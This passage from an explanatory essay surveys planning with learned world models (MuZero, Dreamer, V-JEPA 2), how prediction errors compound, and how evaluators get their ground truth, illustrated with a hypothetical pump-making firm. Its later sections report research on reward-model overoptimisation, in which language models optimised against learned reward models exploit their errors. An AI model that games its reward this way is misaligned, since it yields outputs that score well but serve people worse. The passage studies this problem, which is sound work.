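In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues examined the learned model directly. They trained 80 MuZero programs on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing Breakout, an Atari game. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with those the real environment gave.

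Predictions for a program's own policy were very accurate one or a few steps ahead, but errors grew steadily as the sequences lengthened to five or ten steps. Among all possible short sequences of actions, the model's errors were larger for those the program was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made very inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same programs learned later. Searching more deeply will not help to find a better policy if the model's predictions don't show that it is better.

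To see how much this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the search depended on the model's own predictions. They also removed the policy's guidance. This "free search" failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the guidance, search in the learned model improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The guidance keeps the search close to actions the program has already tried, where the model is more accurate.

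These tasks are simple and deterministic, and the researchers note that other training methods may produce models that generalise better. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version of MuZero that also predicted observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the program behaved in much the same way.

This pattern is a problem for using planning in strategy, because the main attraction is that search could find plans nobody has tried, and a MuZero-style model's predictions are least accurate for those plans. A game-playing program can correct its model by trying millions of new plans, which the pump-maker cannot do.

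### Dreamer and the λ-return

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. *Nature* published the work in 2025. The program used one fixed configuration for more than 150 tasks, from robot control to video games, and did better than specialised methods.

Dreamer's world model is *latent*, meaning that it predicts compressed codes instead of full images. An encoder compresses each image into a code, and a second network predicts the next code from the earlier codes and actions. Other parts of the model reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode continues. Because the model has to reconstruct images, it can learn a lot about its environment even when no reward arrives, which MuZero's model can't do. It still needs real rewards to learn to predict rewards.

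The program trains two more networks, an *actor* (its policy) and a *critic* (its value function), on rollouts inside this model. Each rollout starts from a situation in the program's stored experience and runs to a horizon of *T* = 16 steps, with the actor choosing actions and the model predicting what follows. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it follows the actor without looking ahead. Like Sutton's Dyna, it uses planning during training to improve its policy, so it isn't a test of whether extra thinking at decision time can replace training.

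Sixteen steps cover less than a second of Minecraft, so the program needs some estimate of what happens afterwards. The critic supplies it through the *λ-return*, which the program computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*c*ₜ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁], with *R*_T = *v*_T

Here *r*ₜ is the predicted reward, *v*ₜ is the critic's estimate of future reward, and *c*ₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout receives. The program relies on the critic immediately when λ = 0, but when λ = 1 it adds up predicted rewards to the end of the rollout and uses the critic only there.

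For example, a rollout might pass through three situations that the critic values at 2, 4 and 10, with no rewards along the way. With γ = 1 and λ = ½ for simplicity, the last return is 10, the middle one is ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7, and the first is ½ × 2 + ½ × 7 = 4.5. Training moves the critic's estimate for the first situation from 2 towards 4.5, so it now reflects some of the last situation's higher value. The next rollout that ends in the first situation will use this higher estimate to raise the returns of the situations before it.

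Bootstrapping lets short rollouts serve much longer tasks, so the program can value a three-year plan correctly from the pump-maker's one-year records. If market leadership is worth 100 and γ is 0.9, "low costs" gets a value of 90, because a firm can reach leadership from there in one move. "Cash in hand", one move earlier, gets 81, and "small pump-maker", one move before that, gets about 73.

Bootstrapping can spread information about rewards but cannot create it. Suppose there are no rewards and the critic's largest estimate is 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.997, the target for any earlier step of a rollout is at most 9.97, so repeated training shrinks all the estimates towards zero. Bootstrapping also spreads false reward predictions. Hafner and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks can predict large rewards that don't exist, which delays learning, so they start the critic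 and the reward predictor at zero. They also train the critic on rewards from stored real experience, to improve its estimates where rewards are hard to predict.

The discount limits how far ahead a reward can usefully influence the program's choices. At γ = 0.997, a reward counts for half its value about 230 steps in advance and for 5% about 1,000 steps in advance. That is much further than 16 steps, but an experienced human player needs about 24,000 actions to find a diamond in Minecraft. At that distance, the diamond's discounted value is effectively zero, so the program needs earlier rewards or a way to divide the task into parts.

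### Diamonds from practice and from recordings

To find a diamond, a Minecraft player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools, and dig, in a world that is different each time. DreamerV3 was the first program to do this from scratch, without recordings of human play or a sequence of training tasks designed by people. It learned from sparse rewards and about 1,400 hours of play. Its controls were simpler than a human player's, because it could craft items with a single command instead of using menus.

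Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 finds diamonds reliably, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a paper on a modified version, says DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally and suggests that a lack of long-term memory may be one reason. The two reports may be using different measures of success. The original result counts how many trained programs ever found a diamond, so a program could be counted even if it failed in most games.

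Dreamer 4 took on a version of the task that is closer to the pump-maker's situation, because the program could not practise in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the video from earlier images and actions.
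2. The program learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. The researchers had used events logged in the recordings to label success on 20 tasks, such as crafting a stone pickaxe and mining a diamond.
3. The policy practised in rollouts generated by the world model, with the learned reward predictor as its judge and a critic to estimate what came after each rollout.

The researchers tested the program in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It found diamonds in seven of them (0.7%), but had found none before the third stage. Seven successes are few, but the program also got better at the steps leading to a diamond. The share of games in which it made an iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, while the share for the easier stone pickaxe hardly changed, from 89.4% to 90.1%. Practice in the model thus improved on what the program had learned by imitation, and it helped most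 with the hardest steps.

However, people supplied the long-term plan. During the test, the program took its instructions from a fixed list of 25 subtasks, from mining logs and making planks to mining a diamond. The learned policy had to carry out each subtask, but it didn't have to work out that a furnace would be useful ten minutes later. The researchers describe the result as a demonstration of successful long-horizon strategies, but they list discovering such subgoals automatically as future work. An equivalent system for the pump-maker would learn how to buy a supplier, but someone would have to tell it that the firm should buy one.

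The world model was also accurate only over short periods. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the new model's context covers just 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. It could not have simulated a whole 20-minute search for a diamond.

Two precautions in the training address the dangers that He and colleagues and Hamrick and colleagues found. The researchers penalised the policy for straying too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation, which keeps it near situations that the recordings cover. They also trained the prediction of future images on a uniform sample of the recordings, without adding extra successful sequences, so that the model would not overestimate the chance of success. A world model of business trained mainly on case studies of successful acquisitions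 would overestimate how often acquisitions succeed.

The best evidence for the second premise is a separate experiment in which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave the world model all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of them. The model gained 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. A model can therefore learn most of what it needs for short predictions from video, with little information about actions and no rewards. The test predictions covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

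All of these programs, including Dreamer 4, learned from real evidence of success at the kind of task researchers later tested them on. In the table, "final results" means a signal for the outcome of the whole game or task.

| System | Rules | Rewards along the way | Final results | Demonstrations | Live interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, board games | Complete | None | Win, draw or loss | None | Self-play |
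| MuZero, board games | Legal moves in the actual position only | None | Win, draw or loss | None | Self-play |
| MuZero, Atari | None | Points scored | No separate signal | None | 20 billion frames per game |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | None | Sparse rewards | No separate signal | None | About 1,400 hours |
| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | None, but a fixed list of subtasks during the test | Success labels for subtasks | Success label for mining a diamond | 2,541 hours | None during training |

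## Models trained only to predict, and how their errors grow

The purest test of the second premise is a *prediction-only model*, a world model trained to predict observations or their encodings without any reward or result. Robotics researchers have built several, and planning with them works well over short distances. If the pump-maker could build a similar model of its market, it would need records of what followed each move but would not have to wait to see how a ten-year strategy turned out.

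### Predicting codes instead of images

Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of this approach, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 and founded AMI, a company that builds world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* summarises his 2022 argument that a model wastes capacity on details such as lighting if it has to reconstruct every pixel.

LeCun's alternative is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present and next images into codes, and a predictor learns to predict the second code from the first. Training compares the predicted code with the actual one and never produces an image, whereas Dreamer's model also had to reconstruct its input images. The encoder could give every image the same code, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Researchers prevent this by training the encoder first and then freezing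 it, or by adding a penalty when the codes bunch together.

The *Roadmap* agrees that getting every pixel right is the wrong goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a code has lost. A planner can't consider anything the code leaves out, which is also true of planning with MuZero's model.

LeCun also argues that this approach will achieve more than language models, which he considers useful but not a path to human-level intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* adds the complaints that language models predict likely words but lack factual knowledge, and that they keep no lasting memory of their experience.

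Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* gives a further argument, that language models' errors accumulate exponentially because they produce text one token at a time. The arithmetic is the same as for the chance of avoiding a dead end for 50 steps in a row, and it assumes that the model never notices and repairs a mistake. The argument also applies to world models, because a rollout feeds each prediction into the next. Error accumulation is therefore a weak reason to prefer JEPA models to language models, at least for long plans.

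### Planning towards a picture of the goal

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control system that plans with a model trained only to predict. The researchers first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters to fill in missing parts of videos, using 22 million videos and images, mostly from the internet. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The predictor learned to predict the encoder's code for the next image from the code for the current image and the arm's current position and next movement. The recordings included both successes and failures, and the training used no labels for the task, the reward or whether an attempt had worked.

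To give the robot a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The system then repeats four steps.

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal image.
2. It samples several hundred possible action sequences at random and predicts the code that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the sequences whose predicted codes are closest to the goal's code, samples new ones around them, and repeats this about ten times.
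4. It carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new image and starts again.

The third step is the *cross-entropy method*, a common way to search over continuous movements. The evaluator sums the absolute differences between the predicted code and the goal's code, so it uses no learned value function. In a timed test, the system considered 800 samples per round and took 16 seconds to choose each action.

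The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data and ran each task ten times in each one. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
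| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo learned from more than a million recorded robot movements before the researchers trained it further on the same robot dataset, while V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from about 23,000. These results support the second premise for short physical tasks, because the world model learned what actions do without any information about success.

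People still supplied much of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the system a final goal image and two intermediate ones, which showed the object in the gripper and then near its destination. The system had a fixed four steps for the first image, ten for the second and four for the last. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. They note that without the intermediate images, the system would have to plan further ahead, which would let prediction errors accumulate and make the number of possible action sequences grow exponentially.

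### Why a distant goal is a poor guide

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) measures how the success rate of this kind of planning falls as the goal gets further away. The tests used LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model with 18 million parameters, in Push-T, a simulated task in which the program pushes a T-shaped block to a set position and angle. Planning directly towards the goal image succeeded in 94.53% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away, but in 3.52% when it was 75 steps away. It never succeeded from random starting positions.

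They then trained a second model to predict what the scene should look like 25 steps later. The planner uses each prediction as a *subgoal* to plan towards, then gets the next one. With subgoals, success at 75 steps rose to 91.80%, and from random starts it reached 82.42%. The world model was unchanged, so its predictions were good enough for the task once the planner had nearby targets.

The subgoal model, however, learned only from successful demonstrations. By filtering out the failures, the researchers gave the system information about outcomes that the world model was trained without. The system may need little of this information, since it still succeeded in 76.17% of trials from random starts with 200 demonstrations instead of 8,318. But the subgoal model doesn't take a goal as input, so it can lead only to the kind of outcome its demonstrations share. These results are preliminary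 and come from a single task.

Real robots show the same pattern. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) tested four pick-and-place tasks with 20 trials each. A planner that received a photograph of the finished task failed in all 80 trials. When a video generator supplied subgoals from a written instruction, success rose to 55.0%. It reached 68.8% when the search also started from actions suggested by a learned policy, which succeeded only 13.8% of the time by itself. All three planners used the same world model and looked only two steps ahead. The world model had learned partly from about five hours of random play, but the researchers had tuned the video generator and the policy on 40 successful demonstrations.

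Liu and colleagues explain that the photograph was not enough because the arm has to reach for the cup before moving it into a bowl, and reaching can make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that looks two steps ahead calculates that the distance to the goal has increased and rejects the move. It can then get stuck in a *local minimum*, a situation that looks more like the goal than neighbouring situations do, even though the task is unfinished. The pump-maker could face the same problem if it scored each year by its resemblance to a market leader. Buying a supplier might first leave the company with more debt and less cash, so the planner would reject a purchase the company needed.

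Looking further ahead should solve this, but long plans are hard to optimise. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) examines planners that use *gradients*, which measure how the predicted result would change if each action changed slightly. In a 50-step plan, the effect of the first action passes through the model 50 times. If each pass doubles a small change, 50 passes multiply it by about 10¹⁵. If each pass halves the change, almost nothing remains. Either way, the gradient is a poor guide to improving early actions.

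The researchers' own planner, GRASP, adjusts the intermediate situations along with the actions, so it can start with an impossible route, such as one through a wall, and gradually make each step agree with the model. Random changes to the intermediate situations help it escape local minima, and it periodically checks the whole plan with an ordinary rollout.

GRASP helps, but success still falls quickly with distance. *GRASP*, a poster on the method by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, reports that the planner succeeded in Push-T 59.0% of the time at 40 steps, 26.2% at 60 and 10.4% at 80. The cross-entropy method's success rate fell from 61.4% to 2.8% over the same range. In the poster's tests with LeWorldModel, over what appears to be the same 75-step distance as in Masip's experiment, the cross-entropy method succeeded 22% of the time and a version of GRASP 46%. The 3.52% figure therefore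 depends partly on the test conditions, and better search can recover some of the loss without any examples of success. Both results are still far below the 91.80% achieved with learned subgoals.

An earlier paper, *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023), found that policies trained on enough data beat its gradient-based planner, because the planner got stuck in local minima. This limits how far the first premise applies to continuous control, where search can replace practice only if it finds good movements.

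### How small errors add up

Even a perfect search depends on the model's predictions. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on how much small errors at each step can distort the estimated value of a long plan.

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and the planner knows these rewards exactly, so the only errors are in the model's predictions of what happens next. With a discount factor γ, a plan can be worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any set of next situations, across all situations and actions. For a given policy, let D be the largest difference between its value in the model and its true value, across all starting situations.

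1. The immediate reward is the same in the model and in reality. Any difference in value therefore comes from later steps, which the discount multiplies by γ.
2. Even if the model predicts the next situation correctly, it may misjudge that situation's value. By definition, this adds at most D.
3. The model may also give the wrong probabilities for the next situation. At most ε of the probability is in the wrong place, and two situations can differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this adds at most ε/(1 − γ).
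4. Together, these give D ≤ γ[D + ε/(1 − γ)]. Solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001, or 99. A plan can be worth at most 100, so a model whose probabilities are never off by more than 1% comes with almost no guarantee. The bound grows roughly with the square of the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The third column below gives the lemma's bound for ε = 0.01, and the last column gives the largest error possible under the same assumptions.

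| Discount factor γ | Most a plan can be worth | Lemma's bound on the error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

The last row uses the discount factor from MuZero's Atari training and from DreamerV3, and its bound is more than three times the largest possible value. The bound overstates the danger because it counts each new error in full, even if an earlier error has already made the simulation diverge from the real environment.

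The largest possible error requires mistakes with permanent effects. Suppose the pump-maker has a perfectly secure business that earns 1 every year, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. A model that wrongly gives it a 1% chance of permanent ruin each year would value the firm at about 50. If ruin lasted only one year, the same 1% error would reduce the value by less than 1. Errors in predicting bankruptcy, a lost reputation or a change in the law are therefore much more dangerous than errors in predicting one season's sales.

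The lemma's bound is also a worst case because it uses the largest error in any situation and assumes that all the errors push the value in the same direction. In practice, some overestimates and underestimates cancel out. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points out of 100, ε would have to be about 0.1%, but an ordinary model might be as accurate with much larger errors at each step.

### More accurate models that planned worse

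The lemma gives only an upper limit, so a model with smaller one-step errors does not necessarily produce better plans. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found an example while trying to reproduce LeWorldModel's results on TwoRoom, a simulation in which a point moves around two rooms connected by a door. Singh compared three trained versions of the model on the same 50 episodes. A prediction error of 1 on Singh's scale means the model does no better than assuming that nothing moves.

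| Version | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps away | Success, goal 100 steps away, limit of 50 steps | Success, goal 100 steps away, limit of 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original researchers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The distances come from recorded movements that often wandered, so a planner can sometimes reach a "100-step" goal in under 50 steps. The more accurate a version was, the more often it reached nearby goals, but the least accurate version was by far the best at reaching distant ones. With the 50-step limit, the two more accurate versions tended to travel too far, and on average they finished further from the goal than random movement did. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the search to choose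 more extreme actions, but he did not test this.

The experiment can't establish that accuracy itself was harmful. Each version came from a single training run, and the least accurate one received one image at a time while the other two received three, which could also explain the difference. Singh had found in his own work that such comparisons can mislead. In a carefully planned test, an early version reached 79.1% of goals in the same room but only 40.0% of those at the same distance in the other room, and the effect vanished when he repeated the test with the corrected version. Still, anyone who chose among these three models by one-step error would have picked a poor planner for distant goals.

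One-step error is still the error developers can measure quickly. The pump-maker could check a market model against one-year records and find that the newest version is the most accurate. Testing directly whether that version is also the best for a ten-year plan would take ten years.

### How search exploits a model

The lemma's ε has to bound the model's error for every situation and action, including those nobody has tried. Training usually measures the average error on recorded cases, which can be far smaller than ε. The difference matters because search tends to pick the plans the model overrates most, which is the model exploitation described in the first section.

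Psenka and colleagues found a clear case of this. They took situations far from the goal and searched for small changes to their codes that would make the model predict success. After a tiny change, the model predicted that doing nothing would reach the goal in one step. Image classifiers have a similar, well-known weakness, in which a change too small for a person to notice can alter the program's answer. The cause is also similar. The codes have many dimensions, and the training data cover only a small part of that space, so the model's predictions elsewhere can be almost arbitrary.

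GRASP avoids this by using the gradients for actions and ignoring those for the model's input situations. Actions have few dimensions and the training data cover them well, so their gradients are more reliable. But the researchers prove that no differentiable scoring rule can ignore the situation gradients entirely and still have physically possible plans as its best solutions, so GRASP needs periodic rollouts to bring plans back into agreement with the model. These rollouts come from the model itself, so they can't reveal where it is wrong about the world.

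V-JEPA 2-AC uses a simpler safeguard. It limits each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in its training data. This keeps plans close to what the model was trained on, but it rules out a larger movement even when one would be best.

### Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

Other methods reduce exploitation by limiting how much the planner relies on the model. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), introduced in 2019, uses short rollouts that start from real situations, as Dreamer does, so errors have little time to accumulate. However, MBPO needs a value function to estimate what happens after the rollout ends, and it learns this function from rewards, which a prediction-only model lacks. If the planner instead uses distance to a goal image, a short rollout brings back the problem of the cup and the bowl.

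MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 for learning from fixed records, make the planner avoid situations in which the model may be wrong. Both train several models on the same records to estimate where predictions are unreliable. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty

Here λ sets how cautious the planner should be. MOReL instead divides situations and actions into known and unknown. If the models disagree by more than a set amount, the simulation ends there with a large penalty.

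These penalties would still allow some new plans. The three-year route to market leadership in the first section combined moves that different firms had already made, so each step would count as familiar. But the planner would tend to reject a move that no firm had tried, even if it was excellent. The uncertainty estimates can also fail. If all the records come from a period of low interest rates, every model may make the same wrong prediction, with high confidence, about the effects of rising rates.

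### Longer steps

A planner can also reduce the number of predictions by making each one cover more time. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that rearranges blocks. Its world model predicts the result of a whole skill, such as moving one block onto another, in one step. A separate policy carries out the skill's 256 small movements. A task that needs six skills requires six predictions instead of 1,536.

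The best version succeeded in more than 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills, but did worse on longer ones. The researchers found that the search, not the world model, limited success on these longer tasks. This version relied on people to label the skill in each demonstration and write rules for when the robot could use it. The best alternative without labels did equally well on single skills, but its success rate was only half to three-quarters as high on tasks of two to five skills.

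For the pump-maker, the equivalent would be a model that predicts the result of "enter the German market" instead of the result of every hire and sales call. The model might then cover ten years in only a few predictions, but its training records would need to include many complete market entries. Each entry takes years, so this remedy brings back some of the shortage of feedback that planning was supposed to avoid.

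### Replanning

The most common remedy is *replanning*. The system carries out only the first part of a plan, observes the real result and plans again from there, as V-JEPA 2-AC does after every action. If a robot arm moves 8 centimetres instead of the predicted 10, the next plan starts from the arm's actual position, so the error doesn't carry over into later predictions.

Replanning needs observations during the task but no final result. For the pump-maker, that means looking at its cash, customers and costs each year, which it does anyway. In the earlier example, a three-year forecast was right only 73% of the time. If the firm observes its position every year, each new plan starts from its actual position, and the first year's prediction is again right 90% of the time. The firm can also train the model on these observations long before it knows whether the strategy has worked.

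Replanning can't correct a planner that keeps making the same mistake. Singh's planners chose about 25 steps at a time, so the 150-step limit allowed roughly six plans instead of two. With the extra plans, the least accurate version's success rate rose from 54% to 80%. The original researchers' version improved only from 12% to 14%, because it kept moving in the wrong direction.

It also works only if the system can recover from its first move. A robot that misses a cup can reach for it again, but a firm that has borrowed heavily to buy the wrong supplier may not be able to undo the purchase. Yearly observations can show that the pump-maker has fewer customers than the model predicted, but not whether a stronger position in year ten will make up for losing them.

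## How imagined outcomes are judged

Even if the pump-maker had a perfect simulator that could show what follows from any plan, it would still have to choose among the outcomes. One plan might bring more market share and more debt, another steadier profits and fewer jobs, and a simulator does not rank them. The choice is harder if the firm trusts its simulator for only two years, because it then has to judge from its position in year two whether it is on course to do well in year ten. The argument's third premise is that an evaluator can make such judgements without access to real outcomes.

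### Where evaluators get their ground truth

| Evaluator | What the pump-maker would use | Source of ground truth | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Market value in year ten | The owners' decision about what counts as success | Whether the firm is on course before year ten |
| Measurable quantity | Simulated profit in year two | Company accounts | Spending that pays off later |
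| Distance to a goal | Resemblance to today's market leader | An example of success that someone chose | Good routes that first lead away from the goal |
| Human approval | The board's rating of a plan | The directors' experience of earlier plans | Merits and faults that the directors don't see |
| Language model | A model's rating of a written plan | Text about past firms, and people's ratings of earlier answers | Faults that the text and the raters also missed |

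A fixed rule is enough to judge a finished game of chess. Market value could serve as that rule for the firm if the owners agreed on it, but only at the end. Profit in year two is known much earlier, but the firm needs some reason to believe that it leads to success in year ten. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar example from nutrition. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Weighing the dieters after a month would be quick and objective, but it would answer only a small part of that question.

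Directors can judge an unfinished plan because they have seen other firms two years into a strategy and later learned how those firms fared. A language model has learned from text about such firms. A value function learns from rewards, so it holds similar knowledge in numerical form. All three can judge a plan before its result is known, but they depend on the results of earlier plans. The third premise is therefore plausible only in a weaker form, in which the evaluator learns from past outcomes and applies what it has learned to new plans. The accuracy it needs depends on how many plans the search compares.

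### The optimiser's curse

The first section described a thousand equally good plans, where the winner's high score was pure error. Real plans differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds independent, normally distributed noise to each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the expected true value of a plan with a given score:

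expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

If the true values of 1,000 plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in their scores also has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed numbers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring plan scores about 4.6. Half of the variance in the scores comes from noise, so the plan's true value is on average about 2.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the highest score is about 10.3, but only a tenth of the variance comes from differences in true value, so the plan's true value is on average about 1.0. Decision analysts call this gap between score and value the *optimiser's curse*.

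| Plans compared | Winner's score, noise of 1 | Winner's true value | Winner's score, noise of 3 | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

The curse is fairly mild in this form. The firm will be disappointed, but it still does better than if it picked a plan at random, and comparing more plans always helps. It can avoid the disappointment by multiplying every score by the fraction in the formula, and the same plan will still score highest.

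The choice does change when the evaluator is more reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose 500 of the plans resemble what firms have done before, with noise of 1, and the other 500 are new, with noise of 3. The best-scoring new plan will score about 9.6 and the best-scoring familiar plan about 4.3, so the planner will nearly always choose the new one. Yet the new plan is worth about 1.0 and the familiar one about 2.1. Multiplying the familiar scores by a half and the new scores by a tenth would correct the mistake, but the firm has to learn those fractions by comparing its evaluator's past scores with actual outcomes, including for unusual plans.

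### Errors that do more damage than noise

A firm can reduce independent noise by averaging the ratings of more evaluators. If nine evaluators each have noise of 3 and make unrelated mistakes, their average has noise of 1, and the plan they rate highest out of 1,000 is again worth 2.3. But if all nine learned from the same business magazines and overrate bold acquisitions by the same amount, their average overrates them by that amount too. A search over many plans will then tend to return bold acquisitions, and adding more evaluators of the same kind won't help.

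The size of the rarest errors matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider a planner that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold, and assume that errors are independent of true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the values, the average true value of the accepted plans approaches the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and there is no limit on how good a plan can be, that average instead rises without limit.

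If plans' true values and the errors in their scores follow normal distributions of equal width, a score of 10 most likely combines a value near 5 with an error near 5, because two large deviations are more probable than one enormous one. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error is the more likely explanation. Suppose gross errors of between 10 and 1,000 inflate the scores of ten of the 1,000 plans. The plan with the largest error will almost certainly score highest, and since the error is unrelated to the plan's merit, that plan is worth no more on average than a random one.

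Long-term business forecasts can easily produce such errors because growth compounds. An evaluator that accepts a growth rate of 60% a year for a firm that won't grow at all will overstate its sales in year ten by a factor of about 110. True values may also have heavy tails, since a few firms become vastly larger than the rest, which would make high scores more trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score language models' answers, and found mostly light tails. But their reassuring result requires errors to be independent of true values, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

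The first section mentioned a more general objection, that maximising a learned measure A pushes towards plans where it differs from the true measure M. Barak, who raised it in the discussion of his essay with Edelman, expects this to happen with extreme plans. The problem would be small if A were never wrong by more than some amount ε. Let *a* be the plan with the highest A and *m* the plan with the highest M. Then

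M(*a*) ≥ A(*a*) − ε ≥ A(*m*) − ε ≥ M(*m*) − 2ε

so plan *a* is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. But as with the world models in the previous section, training makes A accurate only on average over recorded cases. Barak concludes that developers should give AI systems concrete goals that people can measure, such as a faster website, instead of having them learn a long-term measure of success.

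### Optimising a learned reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Having people judge the results at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored those answers.

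The true score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. The simplest method was *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the true score *R* followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's behaviour, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended the test to 60,000. It implies that the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if the score peaked when choosing the best of 100 answers, the gain would be gone when choosing from roughly 5 million. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log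 *d* in place of the second *d*.

Independent noise can't explain the fall, because under the formula for the optimiser's curse, expected value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it is useful. Similarly, an evaluator trained only on cases where moderate borrowing succeeded might give its highest scores to plans that would leave the pump-maker with ruinous debts.

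Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters had little effect on overoptimisation, and the true score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original behaviour didn't improve the trade-off either, and had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early.

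Because another model supplied the true scores, the experiment leaves out any difference between people's ratings and what they want. But later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality.

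Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much data an evaluator needs. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true value grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

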